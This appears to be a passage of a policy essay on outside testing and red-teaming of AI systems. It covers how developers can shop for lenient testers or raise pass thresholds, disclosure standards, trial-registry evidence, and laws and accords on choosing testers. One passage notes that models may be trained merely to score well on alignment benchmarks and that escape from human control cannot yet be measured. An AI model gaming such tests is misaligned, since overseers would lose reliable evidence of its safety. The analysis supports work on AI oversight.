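The tester knows what it asked for, what the bank refused and how the judge scored each attack, but it may not know that another firm began work in March. A public register would solve this if every tester recorded each contract when signing it and customers could search the register by client. A bank could still hire a firm that doesn't use it.

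A chatbot's testing history can matter more than its latest result. In the earlier example of five testing firms, a pass on a first and only test left an 18 per cent chance that the chatbot was unsafe. If the pass came on the third test, after two failures and with no changes to the chatbot in between, the chance was 93 per cent. The customer can also ask about abandoned tests, though these aren't the same as failures, since budgets and suppliers change.

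### What the published standards require

Official guidance is most demanding about the technical lines. *Best Practice* (2026) advises outside testers on automated tests, mostly of what models can do. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends that testers record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones, along with the number of attempts per question and whether the model's safeguards were on. It also recommends that they check the judge against human verdicts on a representative sample.

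One of the network's rules is that testers who adjust prompts or settings should do so on one set of questions and report results on another, which nobody looks at during the adjustments. The network suggests starting with 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the final result. Without such a split, the bank and its tester could keep adjusting the test until the same 100 attacks gave a rate they liked, and this leniency would be easy to miss.

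The network's advice doesn't cover red teaming or the interpretation of results, so it doesn't settle where a pass threshold should be. The network also asks mainly for records, and a tester can keep a complete log of discarded settings but show it only to the client.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, lists what testers should publish: the judge's prompt and version, the extent of human checks on the judge, the tested model's version and settings, confidence intervals, and the tester's relationship with the developer. The list has no item on pass thresholds, registration or abandoned tests. A tester that followed it would have to explain how it calculated the bank's 4 per cent, but would not have to disclose that the bank had raised the threshold or dropped another firm.

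AEF-1, a standard and checklist that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025, includes rules on ties between tester and client. The system's provider must not have organisational or financial control over the tester, and the tester must disclose potential conflicts of interest. These include a competitor's equity stake in the tester, and staff who work for the provider or its direct competitors during the evaluation. Dave and colleagues note that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions. Testers had a large part in writing these rules for their own trade. METR is a founding member of the forum and, according to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs it.

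Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 has large gaps. Its checklist question about employment covers only simultaneous work, so it misses a tester who left the company last month or has a job offer from it. The journal PNAS asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months. In METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the answer to the employment question was still "No". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own process disclosures for the talks, so METR told readers more than the question required.

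Competitors can also have an interest in the result. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of the assessors inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't forbid the arrangement on that ground alone. Shared donors are even harder to see. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes how people and charitable money move between the forum's members and the AI industry. Disclosing the fee for one engagement wouldn't show any of these ties.

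The most ambitious proposal comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, who want every audit to carry one of four AI Assurance Levels. The level tells readers how much the auditor took on trust:

- AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and the authors recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI.
- AAL-2 involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a look at the company as a whole. They want the leading developers to reach it soon.
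- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

A level wouldn't by itself reveal a raised threshold, but other parts of the proposal would make one less likely. Auditors could define the metrics and criteria instead of accepting the company's. Standard terms of engagement would prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and auditors would have to disclose financial relationships. Findings would also lapse when the assumptions behind them stopped being true, so the pass for build 41 might expire the day the bank released build 44.

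OWASP also has criteria to help buyers choose red-teaming vendors. These can help a bank that wants a serious test, but not the bank's customers, who don't choose the vendor. Because the criteria explain how to recognise superficial testing, a client that prefers such testing could also use them to find a vendor that offers it.

| Item | Guidance that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Scope | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (acknowledge what the test excludes); Brundage and colleagues |
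| Access requested and refused | AI Evaluator Forum, in its open letter (be open about the nature of access) |
| Model version | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science; Canadian AI Safety Institute |
| Judge and its errors | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science; Canadian AI Safety Institute |
| Who sets the criteria | Brundage and colleagues (the auditor) |
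| Number of attempts | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science; OpenAI |
| Registration | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
| Other engagements | Brundage and colleagues (terms that prevent shopping, not a list of tests) |
| Payment and ties | AEF-1; Canadian AI Safety Institute; Brundage and colleagues |

The network calls registration best practice, but only in its list of definitions. There it describes testers drawing up and approving the experiments, and even a draft report, before they start work with the model. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning AI evaluations, goes further by building registration into its early stages, so that readers can see whether the results led anyone to revise the goals. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) would have testers try to verify or falsify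 the developer's safety claims. That could have a similar effect, because a developer that has put its claim in writing will find it harder to change what counts as a pass later.

### The developers' own versions

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' trade body, describes outside assessments as a complement to its members' internal risk assessments. It says these outside assessments can, "where appropriate", confirm a company's claims, add independent methods or supply missing expertise. Those purposes are reasonable, but a member that decides when an outside assessment is appropriate also decides whether there will be a result to report.

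OpenAI's May 2026 playbook is more specific, advising that attempts and computing budgets be reported. This would expose a client that bought a short test. It is a demanding norm for a developer to propose, since larger budgets tend to make models look more dangerous. OpenAI's September principles would let developers request redactions, so the tester would need to state how heavily the developer had used that right.

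METR's two reports on Anthropic show how informative such a statement can be. In its review of the risk report, METR said it had described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. The other report lost most of its best evidence to redaction, and METR warned in it that some removals were hard to describe without revealing confidential information. Readers can reasonably give more weight to the review than to the other report.

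A disclosure of redactions covers only what the client removed. In the four-company pilot, METR sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. METR attributes choices like these partly to its need for good working relationships with developers. It stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the public report. Still, a checklist of the client's decisions would not have revealed METR's own omissions, which readers know about only because METR was unusually frank.

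### What trial registries revealed

Medicine has much longer experience with hidden tests. American drug companies must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about the trials they will use to seek approval, so its files include results that never reach a journal. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the files on 74 trials with the published versions. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that suggested a positive result, and only 3 were published as not positive. Doctors who relied on journals would have thought that 94 per cent of the trials were positive, but the FDA had judged only 51 per cent positive.

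Researchers can also change a trial's primary outcome, the measure that decides whether a treatment worked. Doing this after seeing the data is much like moving a pass threshold. Mathieu and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, examined 323 published trials and found that fewer than half had registered a clear primary outcome before they ended. Of the 147 that had, 31 per cent showed a discrepancy between the registered and published outcomes. The study could determine the direction of the change in 23 cases, and in 19 of them it favoured a statistically significant result.

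Registration may have made favourable results rarer. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, studied large heart and lung trials with American public funding. Of the 30 published before 2000, when registration became usual, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published afterwards. But other things changed over the same years. Ordinary care improved, for instance, which leaves a new treatment less room to do better.

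Trial registers didn't stop researchers from switching outcomes. *COMPare* (Goldacre et al., 2019) checked 67 new trials in five leading medical journals against their registered plans and sent the journals letters about 58 that had misreported their outcomes. The journals published 23 of the letters. All five had endorsed reporting guidelines that forbid undeclared changes. The registers let outsiders catch the switches, but editors and reviewers had evidently not been using them.

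An AI register would probably need someone whose job is to compare plans with reports. A bank's customer is even less likely than a journal editor to look up a plan from May and notice that 0.7 has become 1.0. So it seems better to state the change in the report itself, as in the model disclosure, and keep the register for checking it.

### When advisers admit a conflict of interest

Disclosing payment and ties is the easiest norm to adopt, but experiments give some reason to worry about relying on it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar they saw briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could examine the jar more closely suggested a figure to them. Some advisers earned more when the person's estimate was accurate, and others when it was high.

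On average, advisers with no conflict suggested about $16.50, those with an undisclosed conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Estimators who were told of the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they earned less than estimators who were not told. The advisers may have felt that disclosure entitled them to exaggerate, or they may have been making up for the discount they expected.

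The result is less discouraging when advisers can avoid the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept one, and found that mandatory disclosure made them more likely to decline. An AI tester could similarly refuse a fee that depends on the test's outcome, to avoid having to disclose the fee. But a tester can't so easily avoid depending on the client for future work or access.

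Readers may also distrust a source with a conflict of interest without considering how rigorous its work is. *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim et al., 2012) found that doctors who read summaries of invented drug trials were less willing to prescribe a drug if industry had funded its trial, whether the trial was rigorous or weak. Readers could similarly distrust a strict tester because it is paid by the company it tests, which would give it less reason to be strict.

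The settings in the model disclosure should be more useful than the ties. The people guessing the value of the coins knew that their adviser wanted a high number, but couldn't tell how much to adjust for it. A customer who reads that 12 per cent of attacks succeeded at the original threshold doesn't have to guess at that adjustment. None of these experiments involved AI testing, and a corporate buyer with a security team may be better at adjusting for ties than a volunteer looking at a jar, so the comparison supports only a modest preference for disclosing settings as well as ties.

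### Security, secrecy and cost

Few lines in the model disclosure would help an attacker. The Canadian AI Safety Institute advises testers to withhold working jailbreaks and dangerous test questions from the public, and to share them if necessary with governments or the developer. Publishing a threshold, a date or a number of attempts does not reveal a jailbreak. The scope line is riskier to publish because it reveals to attackers that nobody has tested the account look-up. The bank could reasonably delay that line for a few weeks while it had the look-up tested, but a permanent exemption would hide the kind of gap that customers need to know about.

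Commercial secrecy, the other reason Anthropic gives for withholding information, is a weaker objection here. Hardly any of the model disclosure touches on trade secrets, though a public plan to test an unreleased model would reveal to rivals that the model exists. A tester could instead publish a hash of the plan, a short code calculated from the text that would change if anyone edited the plan. The tester would then publish the plan itself when the model was released, or by a fixed date if it never was. Without the fixed date, a developer could hide a bad result by abandoning the model.

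Most of these norms add little work. The judge has already scored every attack, so reporting the rate at three thresholds takes a few minutes. Checking the judge takes longer, but a reviewer can read a random sample of transcripts. In the bank's case, 10 of the 96 transcripts below the final threshold were real failures. A reviewer who read 20 of the 96 at random would have a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. At ten minutes per transcript, the review would take less than half a working day.

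### Whether companies would commission fewer tests

A company that must reveal every test it starts may start fewer. METR seems to have had this in mind when it let companies withdraw silently, since it cites its relationships with companies as a reason for that design. In return, it got unreleased models and raw chains of thought from four developers, which was probably a worthwhile exchange for a first attempt. METR itself thinks future assessments should have clearer disclosure standards.

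In 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that they would stop publishing trials that had not been registered. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin and colleagues, 2005) reported that the number of registered trials rose from 13,153 to 22,714 in those months, as the deadline passed. The figures show that researchers will register in large numbers if someone they depend on insists, though they can't show whether anyone cancelled a trial to avoid registering it. AI companies don't need a journal's approval, so large customers would have to insist instead, by refusing to count a pass on an unregistered test.

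When a bank stops testing because it expects to fail the tests, customers lose little if the tests were for its brochure, but a great deal if they were for finding faults to fix. A sensible compromise is to require full disclosure only for tests that a company cites in public, and to leave diagnostic work private.

The bank could exploit that compromise by calling its first four tests diagnostic, learning which firm is mildest, and registering only the fifth. To prevent this, the disclosure could include the number of earlier private engagements on the same product, but not the findings, and say whether the bank changed the chatbot after each one. Customers would have to learn that a high number is not always a bad sign, since a bank that hires a new red team every quarter and fixes what it finds would have a longer list than one that tested once and stopped.

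## Rules that take the choice of tester or threshold away from the company

A bank could follow all these reporting norms and still choose its tester, pay it and decide whether to rehire it, and the tester would know this while grading the transcripts. Disclosure also works only if readers can act on what they learn. A corporate customer that dislikes a threshold of 1.0 can switch banks, but the victim of a pathogen made with a model's help may never have been the developer's customer.

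Disclosure does even less to prevent catering, because testers can list every setting and still give their clients the benefit of the doubt in borderline cases. Critics of the client-pays model therefore want someone other than the company to choose the tester, pay it or set the threshold. Defenders of disclosure can reply that leniency stops being profitable once enough buyers check, as in the ratings model by Bolton and colleagues, and that this requires no new agency. This is fairly convincing for a chatbot sold to well-informed companies, but much less so when most of the harm would fall on people outside the market.

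### What the rules require now

Most current rules encourage companies to use outside testers but leave the important choices to the companies.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Who picks the tester | Who sets the risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act | Company | Company, which must justify it |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Company, if it uses one | Company |
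| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Company, if it uses one | Company |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted; audits start in 2028 | Company | Company writes the framework |
| White House Accord | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December | Company | Company |
| June 2026 federal framework | Voluntary | Government | Not public |

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, has the strongest wording on testers. In the passage GovAI quotes, signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". A company can skip the outside test only if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must treat the missing test as a source of uncertainty. The company appoints the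 evaluators and defines its own risk tiers, the capability levels at which it would treat a risk as unacceptable.

The AI Act goes further than the code. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so, which takes the choice of tester away from the company. But the Commission can use this power only to investigate doubts about compliance or systemic risks, so it doesn't replace routine testing.

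California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities and its use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't require the company to hire a third party. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it can still raise a threshold, but not secretly. New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) described New York lawmakers as considering annual third-party audits, but the Act as signed doesn't require them.

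In their existing policies, Anthropic promises outside evaluations "as appropriate" and OpenAI promises them "when available and feasible", as GovAI points out. Under either wording, the company decides whether a test takes place.

Illinois has a stricter law, SB 315. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys American laws on outside verification, and SB 315 is the only enacted law on its list that requires audits of frontier developers. From 2028, large developers must hire a competent and financially independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which requires the developer to write and publish its own framework. An auditor could therefore truthfully report full compliance even if the framework is lax.

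### An accord that lets companies hire their own auditors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of oversight: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

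The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. But its text states that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", as quoted by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

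In early December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place by 31 January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company controls both the choice of auditor and the standards, and it can choose the auditor a month before it settles the standards that the auditor will presumably check.

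Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from a rule that demanded them, but the gap is real. Anthropic, for example, wrote its own criteria for independence. Its choice of METR looks demanding, but the Accord would also have allowed it to choose a less demanding evaluator.

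Under the June 2026 federal framework, the government examines the models. An executive order called for voluntary access to top models up to 30 days before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement (Lawfare, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). Fortune (2026) suggested that a longer period might have seemed too burdensome to a fast-moving industry.

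About ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's article argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. The arrangement addresses evaluation shopping fairly well, because a company can't choose a more lenient federal government. But The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell what counts as a failure or whether the government applies the same threshold to every company.

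### Licensing the testers

Several American states are trying to control who may call itself an independent tester. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets organisations earn this status from a state agency by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register by 2029. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five IVOs, Virginia is studying the idea, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence.

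Licensing prevents a company from hiring an incompetent tester or one it partly owns. Qualifying takes testers time and money, which may keep small ones out of the market. The company can still choose the most lenient licensed tester, and in California it doesn't have to hire one at all.

Licensing may not stop testers from being lenient to win clients. The rating agencies that competed for banks' business before 2008 also had government designations, as Kalkar and colleagues point out. Some proposals could strengthen the incentive to be lenient. Connecticut gives companies that pass a verification "evidentiary support" in civil cases, so a pass can save them money in court. Ohio's bill would let each independent verification organization (IVO) choose which risks it assesses, so a company could look for one that doesn't assess its most serious risk. A federal discussion draft, the Great American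 Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, which would remove most of the legal risk of passing a company carelessly.

Regular checks on the testers could restore some of the penalty for inflating results. Kalkar and colleagues want the licensing body to re-examine a mix of randomly chosen engagements, high-stakes ones and those that draw credible complaints. In the ratings model, the tester stood to earn $100,000 by inflating a result and had $2 million of future profit at stake. If the licensing body re-examined one engagement in ten and withdrew the licence of any tester that had inflated a result, the tester's expected loss would be $200,000, twice what it stood to gain. Unlike the risk to a tester's reputation, this deterrent works even if the unsafe system never fails in public. But it requires a competent licensing body, and New York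 City's review of hiring audits shows that an official check can miss most of the problems.

An IVO also needs to be able to say that it doesn't have enough evidence for a verdict. Suppose the tester asks for the records of the bank's account look-up and the bank refuses. If the only verdicts are pass and fail, the tester will probably pass the parts it saw. Kalkar and colleagues recommend making "insufficient evidence" a valid finding, with a report that separates what passed, what failed and what the tester couldn't assess. The bank could still refuse, but it would no longer get a clean pass.

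The extra verdict, "insufficient evidence", can mislead. A tester that doesn't want to offend the bank could give it after finding a failure, and a bank that cooperated fully could receive it because no good test exists for its product. The tester therefore needs to state the reason beside the verdict. Kalkar and colleagues would also have a neutral arbitrator make the final decision on which records the bank has to hand over.

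### Assigning, paying and rotating testers

Random assignment removes the choice of tester. Suppose one of five licensed firms passes 60 per cent of unsafe chatbots and the other four pass 10 per cent. A bank that knows this will hire the first firm. If someone else draws the firm by lot, an unsafe chatbot's chance of passing falls from 60 to 20 per cent. The first firm also stops winning business by being lenient, so it may become stricter.

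With only two firms, one of each kind, the chance after a draw would still be 35 per cent. This is a serious problem at the frontier, where there are few testers and many of them know the developers' staff. According to Curi, one of the lead outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR says Christiano joined after the investigation ended. A strict rule on family ties might have excluded that investigator, and each exclusion leaves fewer people who can do the work.

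Choosing testers purely at random would sometimes assign hacking experts to test a model's knowledge of biological viruses. Kalkar and colleagues propose a compromise in which qualified testers submit plans and an independent administrator chooses among them by rotation or competition. The company could object to a tester with a documented conflict or a lack of relevant skills, but it couldn't name a replacement. The administrator would have to reject weak objections, because a company that could exclude four out of five testers would in effect choose the fifth.

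Taking the choice of tester away from the company can also delay testing. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to a count that Kalkar and colleagues cite. If each test needs a call for bids, a selection committee and a chance to object, the model could be out of date before anyone has tested it. Assigning each tester to a developer for a fixed period would be quicker.

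The money for testing can come from a pooled fund. If 100 banks each pay $60,000 and a test costs $50,000, the fund can pay for all 100 tests and have $1 million left before administrative costs, enough to repeat 20 of them with a different firm. This arrangement keeps clients from deciding how much testing to buy and testers from depending on them for fees. Kalkar and colleagues would require companies to pay into the fund on a sliding scale and would reserve part of it for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original testers could veto.

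The precedents support some parts of this plan better than others. American companies must pay fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, but the fees fund oversight of auditors, and companies still hire their own auditors. Drug companies' fees pay for the Food and Drug Administration to review their applications, not for outsiders to rerun the trials. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is closer to the plan because it can appoint an expert to review a firm and make the firm pay. The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence that assigning auditors and paying them from a common pool can work together.

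A voluntary pool is easier to set up but less secure. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. The trust holds the contracts with board members, so Meta can't simply dismiss a critic. Still, the board depends on Meta to refill the trust. If taxpayers funded the tests instead, testers wouldn't depend on the companies for money, but they could face budget cuts.

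Rotation limits how long one tester can serve one client, so the client can't keep an accommodating tester indefinitely. By itself it seems to achieve little, since auditors under Gujarat's old system reported false readings despite a three-year limit. Rotation also brings in testers who know less about the client, and in Lennox's British study this lack of knowledge made new auditors less accurate. A new team at a frontier developer might spend weeks learning the company's internal tools. Rotation makes more sense if someone other than the client chooses the next tester.

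A ban on payment tied to results is the easiest of these reforms to adopt, and OpenAI says it already follows one. The ban stops a company from offering a bonus for a pass, but the company can still rehire a lenient tester. Kalkar and colleagues would also ban extra pay for finding more failures, since a tester paid per failure has a reason to exaggerate. The ban needs careful wording, because a rule against all performance pay would also forbid Gujarat's bonus and the "vigilant incentives" modelled by Bova and colleagues, which reward accuracy rather than a particular verdict.

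### Who should set the threshold

An independently chosen tester doesn't help much if the company still decides what counts as a pass. Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to decide which risks need testing and standards bodies to define what testers measure. A regulator, court or buyer would then treat the tester's findings as evidence and decide what follows from them. Neither the company nor a tester it might have persuaded would set the threshold.

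The usual objection to a threshold set in law is that it goes out of date. Suppose a law had fixed the bank's limit at a 5 per cent attack success rate with one attempt per request. A chatbot with a rate of 2 per cent would pass, even if attackers later began using scripts that made a hundred attempts per request. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Bommasani and colleagues therefore advise lawmakers to plan for changes to both the number and what it measures.

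For some risks, nobody yet knows what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that it is too early to talk of verifying and auditing, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Developers report results on alignment benchmarks, but their training may only have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. A legal threshold on such a score would look more precise than it was and give developers another reason to train for the test.

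Companies will also try to influence any threshold that lawmakers set. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a draft bill that Anthropic floated to Congress would have the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. They object that this ignores more common harms. However, the threshold for government intervention can be higher than the threshold for failing a test, so a regulator could publish a failure long before it had grounds to stop a release.

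A more modest reform would let the company propose a threshold but not change it alone. In the scheme by Kalkar and colleagues, the tester records its plan before testing begins, and the licensing body reviews any later change to the criteria that follows a dispute over access. If every change went through the same review, the bank could still have argued for raising its threshold from 0.7 to 1.0, but it would have had to convince someone who had nothing to gain from a pass. This would add little work, and lawmakers wouldn't have to guess the right number. But a bank could propose 1.0 from the start, so someone would also need the power to reject the first proposal.

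### Government testers

Testing by a government institute can take away a company's choice of tester and, if the law makes testing compulsory, its choice of whether to be tested. The institute doesn't depend on the company's fee, but it does need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal for compulsory testing by CAISI before each frontier release. Under the proposal, CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only when CAISI had the capacity to finish its tests on time. Removing the deadline would give the agency more power, but a backlog could then delay safe models along with dangerous ones.

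Government testers may also depend on others for equipment. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied three joint exercises by ten members of an international network of government institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and translated test data into Kiswahili, but the published records, which may be incomplete, don't show it running any model. An institute that can't run a test itself can't repeat it either, so it has to trust whoever ran it. The same applies to an institute that borrows access and computing power from the developer it is testing.

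Political influence is harder to solve with money. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump, who signed the Accord, was also considering a board of ten people to police AI safety. There is no evidence that the donation affected the Accord, but an official who appoints testers can favour a donor or punish a critic, and a company can't escape a hostile state tester by choosing another. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the licensing body could be a nonprofit, like the one that accredits American engineering degrees, to protect it from changes of government. The nonprofit would then need other sources of income and legal authority.

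A developer that doesn't pick its own tester has to rely on someone else's vetting to protect an unreleased model, and it can't undo a leak. GovAI suggests supervising testers on the developer's premises, limiting what they can take away and making them wait before joining a competitor. Kalkar and colleagues would have the licensing body check each tester's security and withdraw the licence of any tester that mishandled secrets. These measures would make testing slower and more expensive. They also suggest that a developer can set strict security conditions for testers without choosing among those who meet them.

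### Testers nobody invited

Legal protection for uninvited researchers takes away the company's power to decide who may test its product. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. Some have called for a safe harbour, a rule that shields researchers who act in good faith, and Bommasani and colleagues support the idea. A researcher with this protection could test the bank's account look-up even though the bank had left it out of every engagement, and could publish the result without the bank's approval.

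The main drawback is that real attackers would claim to be researchers. The law could limit the protection to people who use only their own accounts, stop when they reach someone else's data and give the company time to fix a flaw before they publish. Even then, the bank's security staff would have to tell good-faith attacks from similar malicious ones, often before they knew who was behind either.

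A safe harbour also needs to cover more than lawsuits. If the company can't sue a researcher but can still close their account, most of the testing stops anyway. A safe harbour does nothing for tests of unreleased models.
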